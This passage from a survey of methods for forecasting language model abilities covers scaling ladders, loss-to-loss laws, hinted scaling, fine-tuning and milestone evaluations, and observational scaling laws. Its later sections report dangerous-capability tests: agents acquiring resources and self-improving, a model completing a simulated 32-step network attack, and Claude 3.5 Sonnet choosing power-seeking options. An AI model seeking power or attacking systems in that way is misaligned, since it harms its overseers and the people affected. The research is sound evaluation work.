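Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26%, 80% or 82% of its true value, depending on the training text. If the true error rate is 20%, being off by 80% means predicting either 4% or 36%. Errors like these can offset one another in an average.

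Meta used two-stage prediction to choose training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained several small models on a candidate mixture of text, predicted how a large model would do on that mixture, and repeated this for other mixtures. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta used compute to predict the log-likelihood of the correct answer on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, then used a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that log-likelihood. The planned model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, by far the largest target of any forecast discussed here.

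The ARC-Challenge forecast was also an easy test, because the largest Llama 3 model seems to have been on the flat top of the sigmoid, where even a sizeable error in the loss would hardly change the predicted accuracy. The finished models scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9% at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though these scores come after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining).

Bhagia and colleagues aimed to predict accuracy on individual tasks with little compute. They trained a ladder of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 runs took 5.2×10^21 FLOP, 3.2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter target and 1.3% of the compute for the 13-billion-parameter target. Gadre and colleagues and Meta had first searched for the most efficient model at each size, and the fixed ladder avoids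 the compute that search required.

They compared three kinds of loss. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer, and general loss is the loss on web text. The third, which they call TaskCE, compares the correct answer with the wrong ones, so it accounts for the fact that accuracy depends on both. The table gives the error in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Questions | Task loss | General loss | TaskCE |
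|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

General loss has the lowest average error here, at 2.0 points against 3.8 for task loss, and it also does better on average for the 13-billion-parameter model. Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless recommend task loss because it is clearly more accurate on the two largest tests, whose scores are the least noisy. This is reasonable, although nobody could have known before training the target model that the ARC-Challenge prediction would be off by 10 points.

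TaskCE did worst overall because it varies very little between models, so small errors in predicting it become large errors in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options, a TaskCE of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the larger target model, a 0.6% error in predicted TaskCE became a 2.9% error in accuracy on PIQA, and a 4.7% error became a 19.5% error on ARC-Challenge. Given the true TaskCE of the target models, the accuracy fit was better than with task loss, because TaskCE takes the wrong options into account.

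Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of large errors that a developer could check beforehand. They measured how much the loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten checkpoints, and found a correlation of 0.82 between this variation and the error of the accuracy fit across ten tasks. Most of that correlation comes from one task, WinoGrande, which had both the largest variation and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33, which makes the variation a weak warning sign.

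Chen and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) also predicted task accuracy by way of loss, but they used pretraining loss instead of a task-specific loss. They extended the method to use a separate loss for each kind of training text, so that a forecast can reflect a change in the mix of training text.

### Predicting one loss from another

A ladder's results apply to only one collection of text, so a developer who changes the collection has to start again. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to carry results from one collection to another. They trained 528 models on six collections, ranging from ordinary web pages to only code, with the same grid of sizes and compute for each.

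When they paired models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from two collections, the losses followed a shifted power law:

L1 − E1 = K·(L0 − E0)^κ

where L0 and L1 are the two losses, E0 and E1 are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The law is what one would expect if both losses fall towards their floors as powers of compute. Suppose the part above the floor shrinks as C^−0.20 on one collection and C^−0.18 on the other. The second is then proportional to the first raised to the power 0.18/0.20, so κ is 0.9. In the experiments κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so collections differ mainly in how large the excess loss is at a given scale, and less in how fast it shrinks.

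The law held for one 3.3-billion-parameter model per collection, each trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. A law already fitted on one collection also reduces the work needed for a new one. Combined with that law, eight models trained on the new collection gave a much better forecast than they would have alone.

The same kind of formula relates a single model's loss on its training text to its loss on other text or on a task. The relationship is often curved. For models trained on English, each further improvement on English brought less improvement on code, but for tasks such as ARC-Easy, the task loss usually fell faster as the training loss approached its lower limit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

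*LLMs on the Line* examines what shifts such a curve, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Changing the training text shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. The tokenizer and architecture had little effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. The models trained for the study had only about 420 million parameters, so the evidence is strongest for small models. The mixture-of-experts results on GSM8K show that architecture can matter for harder tasks.

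Forecasters therefore need to refit the relation between loss and accuracy when the mixture of training text changes, but they may not need to for a faster optimizer or a different tokenizer.

Loss-to-loss laws predict a model's loss on a task but not its accuracy, and the difference can be important. In *LLMs on the Line*, a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that computing this kind of loss requires a fixed list of answers, which many tasks don't have.

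### Learning the shape from other training runs

The methods described so far assume a formula for the accuracy curve and take a single average loss as input. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) instead gives some tokens more weight than others before relating loss to a task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues also drop the formula and train a neural network to make the forecast.

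The network, called NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters and was trained on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 text datasets. It predicts a model's accuracy on a task later in a new run from the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens and its accuracy on the task at each checkpoint so far. Unlike a curve fitted separately to each task, it can do this for a task it has never seen.

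Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs with new random seeds, new training text and new model families, including one that isn't a pure Transformer. Given the first 20% of a run, its forecasts of the rest were off by an average of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, 44% less than the 3.56 points for a sigmoid fitted to each task. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the sigmoid. The ranges it gives with its forecasts were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%.

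The comparison is not quite even. Hu and colleagues favoured the sigmoid by giving it the true future loss, which no forecaster has. But NeuNeu uses the target model's scores so far, and the sigmoid doesn't. Their tests suggest that these scores matter most, since about 90% of the improvement remains when the network is given only the accuracy curves. The token probabilities supply the other 10%.

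The 66 tasks are nine benchmarks and the 57 subjects of MMLU, so the overall figure mostly reflects MMLU. On MMLU, the sigmoid was off by 3.6 points, hardly better than always guessing the average score in the training data, which was off by 3.9. On the nine other benchmarks, NeuNeu's average error was half the sigmoid's, so its advantage isn't limited to MMLU.

NeuNeu's prediction task is also easier than a ladder's. NeuNeu can predict how a run is likely to finish once the run has used a fifth of its compute, whereas a ladder gives a forecast before the run begins. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with fixed answer choices, and they expect that tasks requiring a written answer might behave differently.

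### Tasks on which small models fail

Fitting a curve that predicts accuracy from loss requires accuracies that vary. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) points out that earlier work of this kind assumed performance on the task was already improving smoothly with scale.

Bhagia and colleagues ran into the problem when they changed their questions so that the model had to name the letter of the right option. The ladder models did no better than guessing. In both target models, accuracy stayed at chance early in training and then rose quickly on every task at once, after roughly 70,000 steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. That timing suggests that the models were learning the format rather than eight subjects at the same time. The two rises came at similar amounts of compute, about 1.2×10^22 and 1.3×10^22 FLOP, although with two models this could be coincidence.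 The largest ladder run used 2×10^21 FLOP.

They could still forecast the final MMLU score to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the accuracy curve to data from the target models' own training after the rise. This required up to half of one model's full training run and a quarter of the other's.

One response is to forecast only the questions on which scores improve regularly. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups questions by difficulty, forecasts scores for the predictable groups, and then adjusts the result to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. Most GSM8K questions were predictable, but on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, many of the difficult questions had scores near zero and were excluded. The adjustment therefore had to cover the questions on which a larger model could improve most.

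van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead make the questions easier until small models can answer some of them. In one version the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In another it includes the whole solution with a share of the words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence each token. As the hint grows, accuracy rises smoothly, even for models that score near zero without help.

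A given increase in hint size raises accuracy about as much as a fairly constant multiple of compute. The fitted curve for accuracy is a sigmoid of β1·C + β2·H + β3, with an adjustable floor and ceiling, where C is the logarithm of compute and H is the size of the hint. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to this sum and a complete solution adds 6, then a quarter of the solution raises accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the task without hints.

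Delphi is a public series of models pretrained at increasing scale. When fitted to Delphi runs of at most 10^20 FLOP, the law predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same runs missed by 13 points, and it still missed by 12 when fitted to runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law.

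A thousandfold extrapolation of accuracy on a task that small models can't do is better than anything the loss-based versions reported. But the method needs worked solutions, and the Delphi result relied on a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt. The researchers also left out families in which every model scored zero, or every model scored above zero, on the original task. This keeps the test interesting, but the 4.3-point figure therefore covers only families in which a larger model had already begun to succeed.

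### Recipe, distance and post-training

Every forecast above assumes that the large model uses the same training recipe as the small ones. Small departures from that recipe can have effects that depend on scale. Meta tried including some of the training problems from GSM8K and MATH at the end of Llama 3's pretraining. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on new GSM8K problems by 24% but had almost no effect on the 405-billion-parameter model's score. A developer who used small models trained this way to predict a large one would have overestimated the benefit.

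Extrapolating further in compute worsens predictions of accuracy more than predictions of loss. With the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the target's compute, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the MMLU accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1.3% of its value. With a ladder that used only 0.1%, the error was about 12%. They also found that a fixed amount of compute gives better predictions when used to train larger ladder models than to train small ones for longer. When they used the original ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter model that took about 220 times the ladder's compute, the errors grew, but the noisier tasks were still the harder ones to predict.

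Post-training is the largest gap between these forecasts and the models people use. Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining stage, before the finishing stage. Gadre and colleagues say they did not consider post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and similar methods can shift task scores considerably without changing pretraining compute, and a forecast that starts from pretraining compute can't account for such a shift.

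The tasks differ too. Nearly all the benchmarks in the loss-based studies ask a model to choose among a few options or give a short answer. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, nobody had tested the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Developers now build these and other abilities mostly after pretraining, using reinforcement learning, which a pretraining ladder leaves out.

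## Which measures show progress before a model succeeds at a task?

When every model so far scores zero on a task, a forecaster has no trend to extend. The alternative is a proxy measure that shows how close the models are to succeeding. A useful proxy must change while the success rate is still near zero, and a model with a better proxy score must be closer to succeeding at the task. The forecaster also needs to know how the proxy relates to the success rate to estimate how much more the models must improve.

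In Barak's analogy of the athlete and the hurdle, jump height shows progress before success. It rises before the athlete clears the hurdle, a higher jump is closer to success, and anyone can measure the height needed to clear it. Language models rarely have a measure with all three properties.

### The probability of the correct answer

For a question with one acceptable answer, the probability the model assigns to that answer is a nearly ideal measure of progress, because it equals the model's chance of answering correctly when it samples its answers. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.001%, 0.03% and 1% to the correct answer to a sum. On a test of 50 such sums, all three would most likely score zero. But the probability rises about thirtyfold at each step, so a forecaster might expect about 30% from the next size up.

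When a question has many acceptable answers, the probability a model assigns to any one of them is only a lower limit on its success rate, so the two are less closely related. On multiple-choice questions, a higher probability for the right option may not mean higher accuracy, since the wrong options often become more probable too.

Measures based on probability sometimes show no early progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley rescored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous measure based on log-probabilities, and the jumps in performance remained. Token edit distance and the Brier score often improve early, but both can improve without any gain in skill.

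### Fine-tuning a small model to imitate a larger one

A small model that fails a task with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after training on a few hundred. Snell and colleagues use this to predict when larger models will succeed without the extra training. They fit scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. Fine-tuning raises E, which means that weaker models begin to succeed. More training examples raise it further, according to

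E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the result without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

For example, if k is 0.01, α is 2 and C is 1.80, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.28 after training on 1,000 examples and at 2.08 after training on 200. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe both of these increases and others like them. When D is 5, scores start to rise at a loss of 1.83, which none of the developer's models has reached.

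Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to saved copies of the smallest model, which performed at or near chance on four tasks, and used the larger two to find the true bend. They counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true value. CoLA, the only new task, involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

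| Task | Error using all saved copies (nats) | Furthest ahead it succeeded, in compute | Error without the last three copies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times | 0.664 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | 0.110 |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 2.217 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 0.616 |

The forecasts were accurate when the small model had nearly reached the bend. Without the last three saved copies, all four forecasts missed the target. An error of 2.2 nats is larger than the loss of most models in the study. On CommonsenseQA, dropping only the last copy raised the error to 0.985.

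A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the loss fell by that much, from 1.675 to 1.575, as the models grew from 13 to 34 billion parameters. At that level of loss, a forecast could count as a success and still be off by a factor of 2.6 in model size, which is more than the warning the method gave on two of the four tasks.

Because the test also included only tasks that the larger models had learned, it can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. That could happen if fine-tuning teaches a small model something that more pretraining would not. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there. Using fewer examples in the prompt, or adding a trained prefix in front of it, hardly moved the bend, but even a very restricted update to the parameters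 moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

One forecast went beyond existing models. The best Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The formula put the bend at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A second method of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size.

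Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less when a model must combine many skills, as an agent does. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers also require combining many skills.

### Partial credit on long tasks

Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes tests of whether agents built on its models could acquire resources and improve themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. Results that record only whether a model completed each task don't distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that fails just before the end.

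In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of getting more information from such tests. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later examined both. One of them, the milestone method, splits a task into ordered stages and starts the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each 30% of the time. It would finish the whole task in about 0.8% of attempts, so a tester would need about 120 full attempts to expect one success. Ten attempts at each stage, or 40 short runs in all, would produce about three successes per stage, and multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

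The other method, expert best-of-N, measures how much human help the agent needs. The model proposes several next steps, and an expert chooses the best one. If the expert typically needs ten proposals to find a usable one, the model alone might get that step right about one time in ten, and three such steps in a row about one time in a thousand.

Both methods give steadier estimates than counting full successes, but Højmark and colleagues found that both also introduce bias. The product of the stage rates can be too low if an agent finds a route that skips a milestone, or too high if it reaches a stage with its files in disorder and does worse than it did from the clean prepared state. With expert help, a tester who counts a one-in-ten chance for each choice among ten proposals will underrate a model that would have chosen well 40% of the time on its own.

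The number of milestones passed can also rank agents wrongly. An agent that always passes the first three of four stages and never the last averages three milestones. An agent that passes each stage 40% of the time, when tested from prepared states, averages 1.6. But the second agent finishes the task 2.6% of the time, and the first never does.

Even good estimates of the success rate at every stage are not enough to predict the chance of finishing a task, because that also depends on how much progress a failure loses. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time and has 100 attempts in total, each at one stage. It finishes less than 1% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, but 99% of the time if it keeps the stages it has passed.

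Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a tester can conclude when an agent fails every run. With four stages and ten failures at each, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of finishing is at most 1%. This bound holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. It assumes that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared states in testing, which the test can't confirm.

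The same questions apply to step counts on a single long task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a practice computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

The average of 16 steps would not have predicted that result. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that gets each step right 95.3% of the time would average about 16 steps and finish 21% of its attempts. A model that always completes 16 steps and gets stuck on the next would have the same average but never finish. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, an average of about 18 steps would correspond to a 30% completion rate, so a gain of two steps could account for the difference between the two Claude models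 or mean nothing.

A better forecast would require knowing where each attempt stopped. If attempts stop at many different steps, small improvements across the steps will soon produce a full completion. If most stop at the same step, the forecast depends on when a model gets past it, and the average won't change much until then. The completion rate is also uncertain, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

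AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models seem to improve. Forecasters can therefore compare two models' step counts only if both had the same compute limit. Even then, the counts are better evidence that models are getting closer to completing a task than of which model will complete it.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

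A model may already be able to do something harmful but do it so rarely that testers never see it. In that case, forecasters extrapolate from a small test to a large number of uses of the same model.

A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 queries, but it would occur about 100 times in 100 million uses. If a test of 10,000 responses shows no failures, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

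Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces a harmful response, rather than recording whether a single response was harmful. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they vary enormously between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

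Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that it tends to follow

−log Q(n) = c·n^(−s)

where c and s are constants. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the left-hand side by the same fraction. They fit the constants to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then read off Q for a larger n.

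The table uses an invented behaviour as an example. A tester has measured the first two rows and fills in the rest by assuming that −log₁₀ Q keeps shrinking by a fifth from each row to the next.

| Number of queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n), the probability for the riskiest query in n | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 100,000 | 2.56 | 0.28% | Forecast |
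| 1 million | 2.05 | 0.9% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1.64 | 2.3% | Forecast |
| 100 million | 1.31 | 4.9% | Forecast |

If ordinary queries also follow this pattern, the average probability of a harmful response over all queries is about 0.85 in a million, close to the behaviour described above. Sampling one response to each of the 10,000 test queries would almost certainly produce no harmful responses, but the forecast from the same queries' elicitation probabilities is about 85 in 100 million uses.

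The forecast is sensitive to the fitted fraction. If −log₁₀ Q shrinks by 25% instead of 20%, the riskiest query in 100 million has a 9.7% chance of producing the behaviour. If it shrinks by 15%, the chance is 2.1%. Since the fit uses only ten queries, one unusual query can change the result.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a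 factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because a computer can calculate that in a single step, but a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

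The method also worked on choices that no one was trying to provoke. In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different job descriptions and then multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power by creating new policies instead of analysing existing ones. The forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. But a model may act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

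Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but the example in the table covers four, and a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. In real use, attackers change their approach when a query fails, and a forecast based on earlier queries doesn't cover a new kind of attack.

### Precursors inside the network

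Some abilities depend on internal mechanisms that a network builds before the ability appears. Barez and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a quantity calculated from a model's internal activity or parameters that changes continuously as such a mechanism forms. The standard example is the measure of the trigonometric method in grokking. Barez and colleagues also describe a study of factual recall, in which the attention patterns that retrieve facts formed while performance was still on a plateau.

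Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers look for the signal in checkpoints saved during training only after studying the finished model. Recognizing afterwards that a signal preceded an ability is much easier than using the signal to predict when an ability will appear.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to make real forecasts and count the false alarms. The forecasts are for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. To learn it, the network first needs an attention head that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the order in which the 30 runs passed it almost exactly matched the order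 in which they developed induction.

A threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high correlation alone can therefore be misleading, because a signal that appears at the same time as the ability will also rank the runs correctly.

Howe then tested a fixed forecast on new runs, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

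To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in the first of these tests. Howe then built a "trap" language in which looking at the previous token helps with ordinary prediction. There, the earlier head formed in all 10 models that could not learn induction, giving a false alarm each time.

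These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a slight improvement in the model's own copying at the same moment as the internal signal. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the study's 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", but zero alarms in 33 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

The timing rule also had to change, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The ratio held in all 5 runs at a new learning rate. Nobody knows why it has that value or whether it would hold for another skill.

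The study is careful but covers only one skill in very small models. It is a preprint by one author, who recorded the predictions in advance in his own public code repository. The alarm follows a single training run, so it can warn that an ability is about to appear in that model but can't predict what a model ten times larger will do. In public models such as Pythia and OLMo, the earlier head does appear before induction, but there are too few runs with identical settings to test the timing. A company training one very large model also has no set of blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

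### Naming the ability first

All of these proxies work only for abilities that someone has already identified. Fine-tuning requires solved examples, and milestones require someone who can list the stages. Jones and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise harmful responses, and Howe relied on earlier research that had worked out how induction heads form. Howe adds that most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor.

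Attempts to predict abilities without naming them in advance have so far given little warning. The POLCA method can find skills nobody had defined, but only after they have formed. In the grokking part of the study, Howe tried a general measure of the network's internal activity that used no information about the task. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a planned follow-up it also raised alarms in runs where the network never learned the general method. It turned out to be detecting mainly changes Howe had made to the training.

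## What can public models reveal about how abilities scale?

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and testers have scored most of them on the same few benchmarks. A forecaster can look for scaling patterns in those scores without training a series of models at different scales. But developers trained these models on different text and with different methods, so compute alone is a poor predictor of what a model can do. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B both score 44% on MMLU, although Phi-1.5 took about a seventieth of the compute to train.

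In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) estimate a model's abilities from its benchmark scores and use those estimates in place of compute in a scaling law. They call the law observational because they fit it to existing models.

### From benchmark scores to components

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, truthfulness, programming and identifying what pronouns refer to in several languages. The researchers assume that all these scores reflect a few underlying capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

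To find the capabilities they use principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, then the next such sum that is independent of the first, and so on. The whole scheme has three equations:

S = γ·B

S ≈ θ_f·log C + ν_f

accuracy on a harder task ≈ σ(β·S + α)

Here B is a model's list of benchmark scores, γ is the list of weights, and S is the list of resulting components. C is training compute, θ_f and ν_f are constants for family f, and β and α are constants for the harder task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid.

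The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### An example with two benchmarks

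Suppose testers have scored three models from family A and two from family B on an exam, a coding test and a harder task. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Exam | Coding test | Component S | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10^21 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.4% |
| A2 | 10^22 | 46 | 17 | 20 | 3.6% |
| A3 | 10^23 | 62 | 29 | 40 | 25% |
| B1 | 10^21 | 38 | 11 | 10 | 1.2% |
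| B2 | 10^22 | 54 | 23 | 30 | 10% |
| B3 (new) | 10^23 | 70 | 35 | 50 | 50% (forecast) |

Among the five older models, every 8 extra points on the exam come with 6 extra points on the coding test. The analysis therefore uses S = 0.8 × exam + 0.6 × coding − 27, where subtracting 27 sets the weakest model to zero. Real scores scatter around such a line, which is why Ruan and colleagues need three components. The fitted accuracy on the harder task is σ(0.11·S − 5.5). The two families form a single curve when plotted against S, whereas they would form separate curves when plotted against compute.

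If B3's developer has already trained it, a tester can run the two easy benchmarks, get 70 and 35, and calculate that S is 50 and the accuracy 50%. If B3 doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to extend family B's trend, in which S rose by 20 from B1 to B2. That also gives an S of 50, but it relies on only two models. If the true gain were 15, the accuracy would be 37%.

The main tests of the method all take the first route. Ruan and colleagues write that they predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, but they used those models only to fit the curve and then placed GPT-4 on it using its own benchmark scores. This is much easier than predicting from compute, and it is useful mainly for deciding which expensive tests to run on a finished model. For the second route, they found that extrapolating from compute within one family usually takes at least five models. Even then, the forecasts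 for each of the two families they tried were accurate on one task and poor on another.

### Tasks that had looked emergent

Ruan and colleagues chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, which took 8.4×10^22 FLOP, and tested them on 30 models trained with more. Many small models were already close to perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and left the maths benchmark GSM8K out of the predictors. The components of the benchmark scores predicted the larger models' performance much better than training compute did, and parameter count was a worse predictor than compute.

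Some capable models fall below a compute cutoff. Phi-2, below the cutoff, scores 49% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, while Llama 2 70B, above it, scores 30%. Ruan and colleagues therefore also moved the cutoff and split the models by accuracy on the task itself. The components had the lowest overall error in seven of the eight comparisons.

Their published curves show how steep the rises are. The next table converts them into Llama 2-equivalent compute, the amount of training a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same ability.

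| Task | 10% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy | Increase from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.7×10^22 | 4.2×10^22 | 1.1×10^23 | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0×10^22 | 1.0×10^23 | 9.9×10^23 | 95 times |
| Unscrambling words | 9.0×10^22 | 1.1×10^24 | 1.4×10^25 | 160 times |
| Questions in Persian | 4.9×10^23 | 4.3×10^24 | 3.8×10^25 | 80 times |

None of these is a jump in the strict sense, but the whole rise in subtraction would fit inside the thirteenfold gap in size between the two largest GPT-3 models. Dozens of models from many families provide points along the rise as well as at its ends. This is good evidence that some of the apparent jumps came from having too few models, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had also raised.

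However, the formulas are a poor guide to what a task requires. For three-digit subtraction, by far the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual pronoun test, while an English test of the same kind has a negative weight. Raising a model's XWinograd score by 10 points, with everything else fixed, would move its predicted subtraction accuracy from 10% to 77%. Such a formula works because scores on these benchmarks rise together in the models it was fitted to, not because skill with pronouns helps with subtraction. It could fail badly on a model whose developer had improved one skill without the others.

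The method's forecast was less accurate for a task that involves converting text into the phonetic alphabet. It rose at roughly the right point but did not follow the real trend. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their eight benchmarks measures the skill this task requires.

### Agents and prompting methods

The second setting was agent tests. Ruan and colleagues used the overall scores from two collections, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. Curves fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the scores of the held-out ones, and both formulas gave programming a large weight.

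However, the forecasts were tested on only two models for AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and one for AgentBoard (GPT-4). When Ruan and colleagues instead held out the top fifth of the AgentBench models, the forecasts were somewhat too low. They also had to take most benchmark scores for the commercial models from the developers' own reports, where the prompts may have differed.

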